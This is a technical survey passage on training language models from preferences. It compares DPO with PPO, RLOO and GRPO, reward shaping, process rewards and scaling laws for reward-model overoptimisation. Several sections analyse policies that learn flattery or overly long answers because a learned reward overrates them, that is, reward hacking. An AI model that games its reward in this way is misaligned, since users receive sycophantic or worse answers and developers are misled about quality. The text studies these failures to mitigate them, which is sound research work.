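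A reward model trained on these comparisons has no label for the flattery either, and may overrate it. But reinforcement learning trains on answers sampled from the policy, so as the flattery became more common, the reward model would score it and the KL penalty would reduce its reward. If its score were low, training would make the flattery less common. Standard DPO never samples from the policy during training, so its loss doesn't respond when the flattery becomes more common.

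### Policies and rewards with different limits

The two methods can disagree even with unlimited labels on every pair, if one network can represent something the other cannot. Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −0.5. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, so the average reward is about 0.17, and β is 0.05.

Suppose first that the policy can favour shorter or longer answers but cannot single out the medium one. DPO fits the preferences best with a slight bias towards shorter answers, worth 0.22 units of reward per step in length. Dividing by β magnifies this bias, so the policy gives the short answer 99% of the time and the average true reward falls to 0.01. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model trains the same restricted policy on the rewards of the answers it gives, which raises the average to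 about 0.21.

If the policy is instead flexible and the reward model is restricted to a score based on length, the reward model learns the same slight preference for short answers. Reinforcement learning magnifies it, so the average is 0.01 again. DPO does not use the restricted reward model, so it gives the medium answer almost every time and averages nearly 1. Misspecification can therefore favour either method.

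In practice both networks usually start from large language models that can represent a great deal, so what is easy to learn may matter more. Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, argue that an explicit reward helps when judging answers is simpler to learn than generating them. One example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route takes a few simple steps, while finding one can take a long search. If a reward model can learn the check from a modest number of comparisons, reinforcement learning can apply it to as many routes as the policy proposes. DPO has to learn to find routes directly from the comparisons.

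In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge the related explanation that implicit rewards rank responses less accurately because the same network also has to learn to generate them. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, the new policy may solve it only about once in 45 million attempts and still rank every answer correctly.

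They then trained both kinds of reward model on Hamiltonian cycles, using Pythia-1B, a small open language model. On new graphs, the implicit reward model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%, yet the implicit model could not generate any correct cycles. At least on this task, then, having to generate cycles does not explain poor ranking.

The result weakens the argument by Swamy and colleagues less, because their argument is about the final policy. A policy that can recognise cycles but never produces one doesn't help someone who wants a cycle, unless some further search uses its judgement to find one. Reinforcement learning is one such search, although it would also fail if the policy never found a correct route to reward by chance.

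### How implicit rewards generalise

Implicit rewards often rank new responses less accurately than separate reward models do. Lin and colleagues reported this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), especially on data that differed from the training set. The gap is puzzling because developers can train both kinds of model on the same preference pairs, with the same loss, from the same language model.

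Razin and colleagues trace it to how each reward depends on the words of a response. Suppose the training data prefer the one-word answer "Yes" to "No", and the test compares "Sure" with "Never". Assume for simplicity that the backbone is frozen. An explicit reward model reads the whole response and applies its head to the resulting vector. If the vectors for "Sure" and "Yes" are similar, raising the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure".

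The implicit reward comes from the probability of each word after the prompt. The training loss depends only on (u_Yes − u_No) · h, where u is a word's row in the output matrix and h is the prompt's vector, so training changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No". The rows for "Sure" and "Never", which do not appear in training, stay the same. Their implicit rewards therefore remain equal, and the model ranks them correctly 50% of the time, which is chance. Razin and colleagues prove this for all unseen one-word answers, however good the backbone's vectors are.

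With longer responses, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance. Making one phrasing of an idea more likely can make another less likely, because the two compete for probability at the same point in a sentence. Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, marked as preferred in the training data, and four that disagree. Both kinds of reward model, trained from four small language models, ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models, which had learned to prefer particular words, were right only about 2% of the time.

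The experiment has only eight training responses, which makes it easy to learn the words instead of the meaning. Razin and colleagues therefore also used UltraFeedback, a large dataset of general chat preferences, and six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They trained all the parameters and tested the results in three ways:

- **New responses from the same dataset:** explicit reward models were consistently more accurate.
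- **The same test responses, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish:** explicit models again did better, though their accuracy also fell.
- **Mathematics and code:** implicit models did about as well as explicit ones, or better.

When they trained on mathematics instead, the pattern was similar, except that both kinds of reward model were close to perfect on new responses from the training dataset. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes weaker generalisation as a trade-off for DPO's simplicity. The results of Razin and colleagues suggest more narrowly that implicit rewards generalise less well than explicit ones to changes in wording, but not to changes in subject.

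The advantage seems to come from reading the finished response before scoring it, and probably not from the scalar head. Razin and colleagues reached the same main conclusions with generative reward models, which read a response and then give the probability of "Yes". Ranking accuracy is also an indirect measure of a DPO policy, because a policy can misrank paraphrases it would never generate and still generate good answers.

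### Incomplete optimisation

Early comparisons favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model. It even beat versions of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores.

No policy can achieve a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the KL-regularised optimum for the true reward, so PPO must not have reached that optimum. The experiment shows that DPO was easier to optimise with the software and settings of 2023, which is an advantage, but it gives little evidence about which method has the better solution.

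GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. When the same policies summarised news articles, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters.

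### Fresh samples from the policy

DPO as Rafailov and colleagues proposed it is an offline method, because the comparisons are fixed before training starts. Developers can also run it online or in rounds, with the current policy writing new pairs of responses, a person or a model labeling them, and training continuing on the new labels. The main benefit is better coverage. If the policy had drifted to giving the flattery 89% of the time, about 99% of new pairs would contain it, and labels against it would quickly reduce its probability.

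People can rarely label every round, so developers often bring back an explicit reward model to do it. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a version of iterative DPO that first fits an explicit preference model to the offline pairs. In its experiments, this model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than a DPO policy's implicit reward did, and it was also more accurate at classifying pairs of newly generated responses. This fits the findings of Razin and colleagues, since a policy's new responses often reword familiar content. A generative judge can also provide the labels, as in the experiments by Raychev and colleagues.

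Labels from such a model contain no new human judgements. They can help only if the model extends the original comparisons to new text better than the policy would. The argument about judging and generating applies here too. If the model scores flattery too highly, each round of training will reinforce flattery.

Sampling also changes what some methods optimise. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes how IPO's solution depends on μ, the distribution of competing responses. An answer that wins 90% of its comparisons against the reference model's responses may win only half against those of a better policy. If developers draw the competing responses from the latest policy, each round therefore changes the objective as well as adding data.

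## How reinforcement learning algorithms use the score

The closed form gives the best policy for a reward, but nobody can compute it for real text, so developers move towards it in small steps. At each step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters. PPO, REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, and GRPO build on the same update but turn scores into policy changes differently, so the same reward model can have different effects under each.

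### The policy gradient and its baseline

For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) · r(x, y) over all responses. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

∇E[ r ] = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

where both averages run over the policy's own responses. A single sampled response therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The algorithm scores the response and moves the parameters in the direction that makes it more probable, by an amount proportional to the score. This is REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which Williams introduced in 1992. No gradient passes through the reward model, so any source of numbers will do, including a program's check or a judge's written verdict. To include the KL penalty, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, replace the score with R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)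 ).

An unbiased estimate of the gradient can still be very noisy. Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time, the answers score 11 and 10, and the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the better answer. The true gradient is 0.25. A sample of the better answer gives an estimate of 11 · 0.5 = 5.5, and a sample of the other gives 10 · (−0.5) = −5. These estimates average to the true gradient, but their standard deviation is 5.25, so it takes 441 samples to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient.

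Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from each score removes all the noise in this example, because both samples then give exactly 0.25. Any baseline b that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average unchanged:

E[ b · ∇log π(y | x) ] = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0.

Researchers call the difference R − b the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

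A useful baseline has to vary with the prompt. Comparisons don't determine how high a prompt's scores are overall, so answers about the moon landing might score around 12 and answers about South Africa around 2. One of the methods that Ahmadian and colleagues test uses the average of all rewards so far in training as its baseline. If that average is 7, the update raises the probability of every sampled answer about the moon landing and lowers the probability of every sampled answer about South Africa. These changes cancel out over many samples, but until then they outweigh the effect of differences between answers to the same prompt.

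### PPO and its second learned function

PPO treats each token as an action, with a KL charge at every token and the reward model's score at the last. For its baseline, PPO trains a value function, or critic, a network that reads the text so far and predicts the total reward still to come. Write V for its prediction. The prediction error at token t is

δ_t = (reward at t) + γ · V(text after t) − V(text before t)

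and the advantage combines this error with later ones:

A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² · δ_(t+2) + …

The discount γ is usually 1 or slightly less, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the sum looks.

Suppose an answer about the moon landing has four parts. The critic predicts a reward of 1.0 before the first part, then 1.2, 0.8 and 1.6 after each of the first three parts. The reward model gives the complete answer 2.0. With γ = 1 and no KL penalty, the prediction errors for the four parts are 0.2, −0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The advantages calculated from these errors depend on λ.

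| λ | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

At λ = 1, each advantage is the final score minus the critic's prediction at that point. The critic serves only as a baseline, so its mistakes add noise but not bias. At λ = 0, the critic's predictions alone determine how much credit each part gets. If the drop to 0.8 was a mistake, training makes a good second part less likely. A policy trained with PPO can therefore learn bad behavior because of errors in the critic as well as errors in the reward model.

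Common settings rely heavily on the critic. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.999 in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. With these values, the final score enters the advantage of the first token in a 200-token answer with a weight of about 0.00003, so nearly all of that token's credit comes from the critic's predictions. When Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ in PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, reward fell steadily as λ went from 1 to 0. They argue that a pretrained policy concentrates its probability on few tokens at each step, which makes its gradients less noisy than in the games and robot simulations PPO was designed for. They therefore see little reason to accept bias in exchange for less noise.

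PPO also takes several optimisation steps on each batch, during which the policy moves away from the version that wrote the responses. It corrects for this with the ratio w of a token's new probability to its old one, and maximises

min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

With ε = 0.2, if a token had a probability of 0.10, the clip removes the incentive to raise it above 0.12 when the advantage is positive, or to lower it below 0.08 when the advantage is negative. The clip limits how far an update changes the policy on each token but does not correct a wrong advantage, so an overrated response can keep gaining probability over successive batches. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the clip took effect less than 5% of the time, and that removing both the clip and the ratio slightly improved results, if anything.

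Adding a constant to every score does no lasting harm in PPO, because the critic learns to predict it. Scale matters because doubling every score halves the relative weight of the KL penalty. Many implementations, including the one Fu and colleagues used, also standardise advantages across a batch. This keeps the size of the update constant but doesn't change the balance between the score and the KL penalty. Extreme scores are especially harmful because the critic is trained on squared error. If it predicts 2 and the score is 10, the squared error is 64, compared with 1 if the score is 3. The resulting correction also changes the critic's predictions for other prompts.

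### One group of scores under two algorithms

The other two algorithms need no critic. They sample several responses to the same prompt and use the scores as baselines for one another. Leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, gives response i the advantage

A_i = r_i − (average of the other k − 1 scores).

Lambert explains that a response's own score has to be left out of its baseline so that the baseline doesn't depend on the response, which makes the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. Subtracting the average of the whole group would do little harm, since it only multiplies every advantage by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of responses in the group. GRPO, which developers also use to train judges, makes a larger change by dividing the difference between the score and the group average by the group's standard deviation.

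Both algorithms then apply the same advantage to every token in a response. Suppose the policy writes four moon-landing answers that score 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.0. The first row of the table gives their advantages without the KL penalty, and the other rows give the advantages for different scores.

| Scores | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0 | 1.33, 0.67, −0.67, −1.33 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
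| The same plus 10 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The same divided by 100 | 0.013, 0.007, −0.007, −0.013 | Unchanged |
| 10.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0 | 9.33, −2.00, −3.33, −4.00 | 1.72, −0.37, −0.61, −0.74 |

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the advantages in RLOO or GRPO, so it does no harm that the reward model leaves this constant undetermined. The scale of the scores has no effect on the advantages in GRPO, but in RLOO it sets both the size of the update and the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

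The last row contains an outlier, and under both algorithms it turns the second-best answer's advantage from positive to negative. RLOO passes the outlier's full size on to the policy, while GRPO limits any advantage to the square root of one less than the group size, or 1.73 for four responses. But GRPO, unlike RLOO, can amplify small differences in score. In the third row, the scores differ by at most 0.02, which may be only noise in the reward model, yet GRPO gives the answers advantages as large as those in the first row. With RLOO, low reward variance slows training on such a prompt.

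Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the policy that training aims for. As Lambert notes, GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, so the division applies to the score but not the penalty. Relative to the score, this multiplies β by the group's standard deviation. With β = 0.1, the effective β is 0.079 in the first row and 0.00079 in the third. The penalty is therefore weakest where the answers' scores hardly differ. The closed form with a single β no longer describes the result, because each prompt has its own effective β, which changes as the policy does.

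PPO may need four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the critic and the reward model. GRPO doesn't need the critic, but it still needs a reward model unless a program can check the answer, although *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a method that does not require an estimated reward model.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 judged each policy's output against reference responses, and the table gives the share of comparisons each policy won.

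| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

PPO's low result with Llama probably overstates the difference between PPO and RLOO. PPO's answers with Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO, which suggests a badly tuned run. The comparison shows that RLOO is easier to get right, which matters to most developers, but a well-tuned PPO might come closer. Ahmadian and colleagues did not examine what happens when a policy raises the learned reward while lowering the true one.

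### Reshaping the score before training

Developers often transform the score before the algorithm uses it. Fu and colleagues compared several transformations by using PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a reward model that ranked about 70% of held-out pairs correctly. They then measured how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting policy. The win rates below adjust for length. The symbols μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores. The starting policy's answers had an average length of 899.

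| Reward after transformation | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score r | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised: (r − μ)/s | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to between μ − s and μ + s | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid: log σ(r − a high reference score) | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Min–max: (r − lowest)/(highest − lowest) | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Centred sigmoid: σ(r − reference score) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Standardising only shifts and rescales the reward, so it cannot limit it. Clipping should, but these clipping limits depend on the running mean of the policy's scores. That mean rises as the scores rise, so the upper limit probably rose with them.

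Fu and colleagues propose the centred sigmoid, which they call Preference as Reward. The resulting reward equals the reward model's prediction of how often people would prefer the response to one from the reference model. If the reference response scores 0.5, scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.0 become 0.82, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.38, and an outlier of 10 becomes 0.9999. Raising the score from 2 to 10 therefore increases the reward less than raising it from 0.5 to 2.

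Centring matters when scores pass through a curved function such as a sigmoid, because adding a constant to every score then changes the gaps between the transformed scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 have the same gap as 2.0 and 0.5, but without a reference score the sigmoid maps the first pair to values only about 0.00002 apart. Fu and colleagues found that an uncentred sigmoid did much worse than a centred one, and that one reference response per prompt was enough for centring. They also report that the reward model's predicted preference matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements fairly well up to about 0.8 and less well above that, so a reward that flattens out at high scores gives less weight to the least reliable ones.

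Part of the improvement may come from shrinking the reward. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so near the reference score it has the same effect as quadrupling the KL weight, and raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate in these experiments. The bound does little to keep the optimal policy from favoring the outlier at the KL weight of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used by default, because the difference between 0.82 and 0.9999 still multiplies the outlier's odds by about 7 × 10¹⁵. The transformation must therefore help mainly by slowing the approach to that policy and keeping the critic stable. This fits their finding that it does little for the best point reached in training but makes it less critical when developers stop.

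In further tests on Anthropic's dialogue data, PPO collapsed when trained on the raw score with Gemma2-9B, whose win rate fell to zero, and collapsed similarly with Llama 3.1 8B. The centred sigmoid prevented both collapses but made little difference with Qwen3-4B. Under GRPO, which has no critic to destabilise, the effect was smaller. Llama's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid, while Qwen3-4B finished slightly higher with the raw score, at 0.84 against 0.81. These results support the explanation that much of the harm from extreme rewards occurs through the critic. GPT-5-nano judged these comparisons. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 from the Gemma2-2B runs and got similar overall win rates.

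### Spreading one score over many tokens

If a four-sentence answer gets a low score because its last sentence is false, RLOO and GRPO lower the probability of all four sentences. Over many samples, the good sentences also appear in answers that score well, so the increases and decreases in their probability largely cancel. The policy can learn this way, but Chaudhari and colleagues point out that it needs more samples than it would with a reward at each step. People can rarely give such rewards directly, because an unfinished sentence is hard to judge.

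The results from Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that the delay does less harm than one might expect. REINFORCE with a running average, which treats the whole response as one action, did slightly better in all three settings than the token-level policy gradient, which uses a learned baseline at every token. But both methods received the same single score at the end, so the experiment compares ways of sharing out that score. It does not show how much extra information about individual sentences would help. Developers can try to obtain that information in several ways.

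Annotators can mark faulty spans of text, such as a false sentence or an irrelevant aside. A reward model then learns to predict the marks and gives a reward at the end of each span. A four-sentence answer with a marked fault in the last sentence might receive 0, 0, 0 and −1. Marking spans takes longer than choosing between two answers, and some qualities, such as a sensible order, can't be marked on any one span.

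A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the prompt and the earlier steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues distinguish models that predict whether a step is correct from those that predict how likely it is to lead to a right answer. A program can estimate this likelihood by sampling continuations from the step. If six of eight reach the right answer, the step gets 0.75. The OmegaPRM method uses binary search to find the first error, which takes about four checks in a 16-step solution instead of up to 16. What counts as one step is less clear. Some methods merge neighbouring steps, and another divides the text according to the model's confidence.

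Two further approaches need no new labels. One divides the final score among the parts of an answer in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which sum to 1 and determine how much the last token draws on each earlier one. If four parts have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, a score of 2.0 becomes 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2. All four shares have the same sign as the total, so a false sentence in a good answer still receives a positive reward. The shares also depend on the reward model's offset, which the comparisons don't determine. With a different offset, the same answer could score −1, and every part would receive a negative reward.

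The other source is a policy trained with DPO, whose implicit reward splits exactly into token rewards of β · log( π_DPO / π₀ ). Suppose training has multiplied the probabilities of a response's four tokens by 2, 1, 0.5 and 4. With β = 0.5, the token rewards are 0.35, 0, −0.35 and 0.69, which add up to the response's implicit reward of 0.69. Unlike attention shares, these rewards can single out a bad token in a good answer. But comparisons between whole responses do not determine how the total divides among tokens, so the division depends on how the DPO policy generalised. The token rewards are also sensitive to wording, as the implicit reward is.

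### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewards for intermediate steps can change which policy is best. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and every correct step earns 0.1. A four-step solution with the right answer earns 1.4, but twenty trivial, correct steps followed by a wrong answer earn 2.0, so training favours the padded solution even though its answer is wrong.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. It adds a reward at each step equal to the change in a number Φ assigned to the text so far, with the later value multiplied by the discount factor γ. If Φ depends only on that text and is zero for every finished response, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(prompt). This total is the same for every response to a given prompt, so comparisons of whole responses cannot detect the shaping, and the best policy stays the same with or without a KL penalty.

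A process reward model that estimates the chance of success can serve as Φ. The reward for each step is then the change in that estimate. If the estimates are accurate, repeating a correct step adds no reward because it doesn't change the chance of success. Adding up the estimates themselves would reward every repetition. Dividing a score among tokens by attention does not meet the condition, because each token's share depends on the finished response. For example, a late sentence that raises the score from 0 to 2 but has an attention weight of 0.1 receives only 0.2. The other 1.8 goes to earlier tokens, so an algorithm that credits each token only with later rewards does not count it toward that sentence.

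The guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't extend to the speed of learning. If an algorithm credits each token with all the reward that follows it, without discounting, shaping only subtracts Φ(text so far), which acts as another baseline. Shaping can direct credit to particular steps only when the algorithm gives nearby rewards more weight, as PPO does when λ is below 1. Errors in Φ then bias the updates just as errors in the critic do. If Φ equals the critic's prediction, the shaped reward is PPO's prediction error δ.

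Process rewards have had mixed results. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that process rewards often beat outcome rewards for choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search, if reliable step scores are available. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better and policies may severely exploit the noisier step scores. A reward at the end can be enough even for very long answers, if it is accurate. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 71.0 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training mainly rewarded correct final answers, and 39.2 for DeepSeek-V3, which the paper uses as the baseline. However, a program checked the answers in training, so the result is little evidence about sparse rewards from a learned model.

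### Learning from the policy's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses the gradient E[ ∇log π(y | x) ], averaged over responses that people wrote. The policy gradient averages the same term over the policy's own responses, weighting each by its reward. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, this lets the policy find good responses that no demonstration contains and also learn from its bad ones. If a policy flatters the reader in a fifth of its answers, supervised fine-tuning lowers that share only indirectly, by making other answers more likely. Reinforcement learning samples the flattering answers, and if they score low, the update directly reduces their probability.

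Ahmadian and colleagues measured what low-scoring samples contribute by comparing RLOO with RAFT, a method that imitates only the highest-scoring of several responses and discards the rest. With two samples per prompt, RLOO won 74.2%, 47.6% and 62.2% of comparisons in the three settings, while RAFT won 72.1%, 37.7% and 58.4%. RLOO with two samples had a higher win rate than RAFT with four in two of the three settings.

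RLOO also tolerated random errors better than RAFT. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the scores, reward fell under both methods, but it fell much further under RAFT once the noise had a standard deviation of 3 or more. Noise easily changes which response scores highest, and RAFT then trains the model on the wrong one. In RLOO, independent errors average out over many samples.

Errors that recur every time the policy gives a certain answer do not average out. The earlier reward model gives the rocket answer a reward of 0, the white suits 1 and the flattery 5. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The average update to an answer's score is its probability times its advantage over the policy's mean reward. When the policy gives the answers with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the updates are −0.27,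 0.23 and 0.04, so training mostly promotes the white suits. Once the probabilities reach 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean reward is 2.1 and the updates are −0.21, −0.66 and 0.87. The reward model has not changed, but the more frequent flattery has raised the mean reward above 1, so training now lowers the score of the white suits, the best answer, and lowers it faster than the rocket answer's.

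## How far a learned reward can be optimised

Overoptimisation begins when training continues to raise the learned reward r but stops raising the ground-truth reward r⋆, or starts to lower it. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers want to know how far they can train a policy before this happens, and what would let them train further.

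### Overoptimisation and test error

A reward model's test error is its average error on a fixed set of held-out comparisons, so it stays the same no matter how the developer uses the model. Overoptimisation also depends on the policy, whose responses change during training.

Random errors in the scores would not necessarily make the true reward fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a case in which the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both parts are Gaussian with mean zero, a response with learned reward r has an expected true reward of

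r · Var(r⋆) / ( Var(r⋆) + Var(noise) ).

With equal variances, a response that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2, and one that scores 8 has one of 4. The policy gains only half as much true reward as score, but further optimisation always helps.

The true reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as its scores rise. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to favour length, which can lead the policy to write longer answers than any the annotators saw.

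### The gold reward model experiment

Finding the turning point requires many measurements of true reward, which would be expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the annotators with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

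They measured how far each policy had moved by d = √KL, where KL is its divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold reward then followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

with separate constants a and b for each method. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β.) The constant b controls how quickly the benefit of further optimisation fades.

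The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, and returns to zero at a divergence of 16. A better reward model with b = 0.125 would double the peak gain, but reaching that peak would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls more slowly than the gain from best-of-n. At twice the value of d where each method peaks, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning still has 61% of its peak gain.

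Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They think the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models gave higher peaks, and the constants changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted all the reward models, so only *b* changed with size. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data did not make up for having too few comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, the validation loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

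A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less gold reward than the smaller one because it started with more, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. KL divergence was a poor way to compare optimisation methods, because PPO needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against learned reward.

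In these experiments, the KL penalty worked only as early stopping. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the learned reward than those trained without it, but no higher on the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

One of the paper's examples shows both overoptimisation and a weakness of the method. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 samples, the small reward model chose "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold model 0.48. From 100 samples, it chose an answer about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, though most people would presumably disagree. The curves therefore measure departure from the gold model's judgement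 and leave out any further gap between that model and people.

### How the gain depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one, in which the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed.

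The theory assumes a large set of possible responses, each with an independent true reward from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to their rewards. However the developer uses the comparisons, the expected gain Δ then satisfies

Δ ≤ s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

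The proof has two halves. The first shows that a limited divergence restricts the gain, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards.

1. For any quantity f, its average under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy.
2. Let f = t · (R − μ), where R is the true reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. The old policy ignores rewards, so R is Gaussian and the logarithm is at most t²s²/2.
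3. This gives tΔ ≤ K + t²s²/2. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/s gives Δ ≤ s√(2K).

The other half shows that limited data restrict the gain, even if the policy can move any distance.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They provide no information about any other response, so its expected reward remains μ.
2. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, the amount by which the best compared response that suits the prompt exceeds μ. Z is zero if no such response exceeds μ.
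3. The value of e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the compared responses that suit the prompt. On average there are at most 2pM of them, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²s²/2).
4. Taking logarithms gives t · E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²s²/2, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. The best choice of t gives E[Z] ≤ s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

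Both limits apply, so the bound is the smaller of the two. With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, log(1 + 2pM) is about 8.7, so increasing the allowed KL divergence from 8.7 to 20 does not raise the bound.

The paper also proves that a developer can come within a constant factor of the bound by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses and choosing the best of those that suit the prompt. Random errors in the labels change the constant but not the form of the law.

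The reward model in this proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the labels. Its average score therefore matches the average true reward under any policy, and extra optimisation makes the gain level off instead of fall. In this theory, the gain falls only if the reward model gives high scores without enough evidence.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from a fixed language model. They applied best-of-n or reweighted the responses using the closed form for the KL-regularised policy, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of optimisation. The table shows how much of the variation in this peak (R²) each formula explained for the reweighted responses. The noisy labels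 came from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

| Reward model and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion, exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

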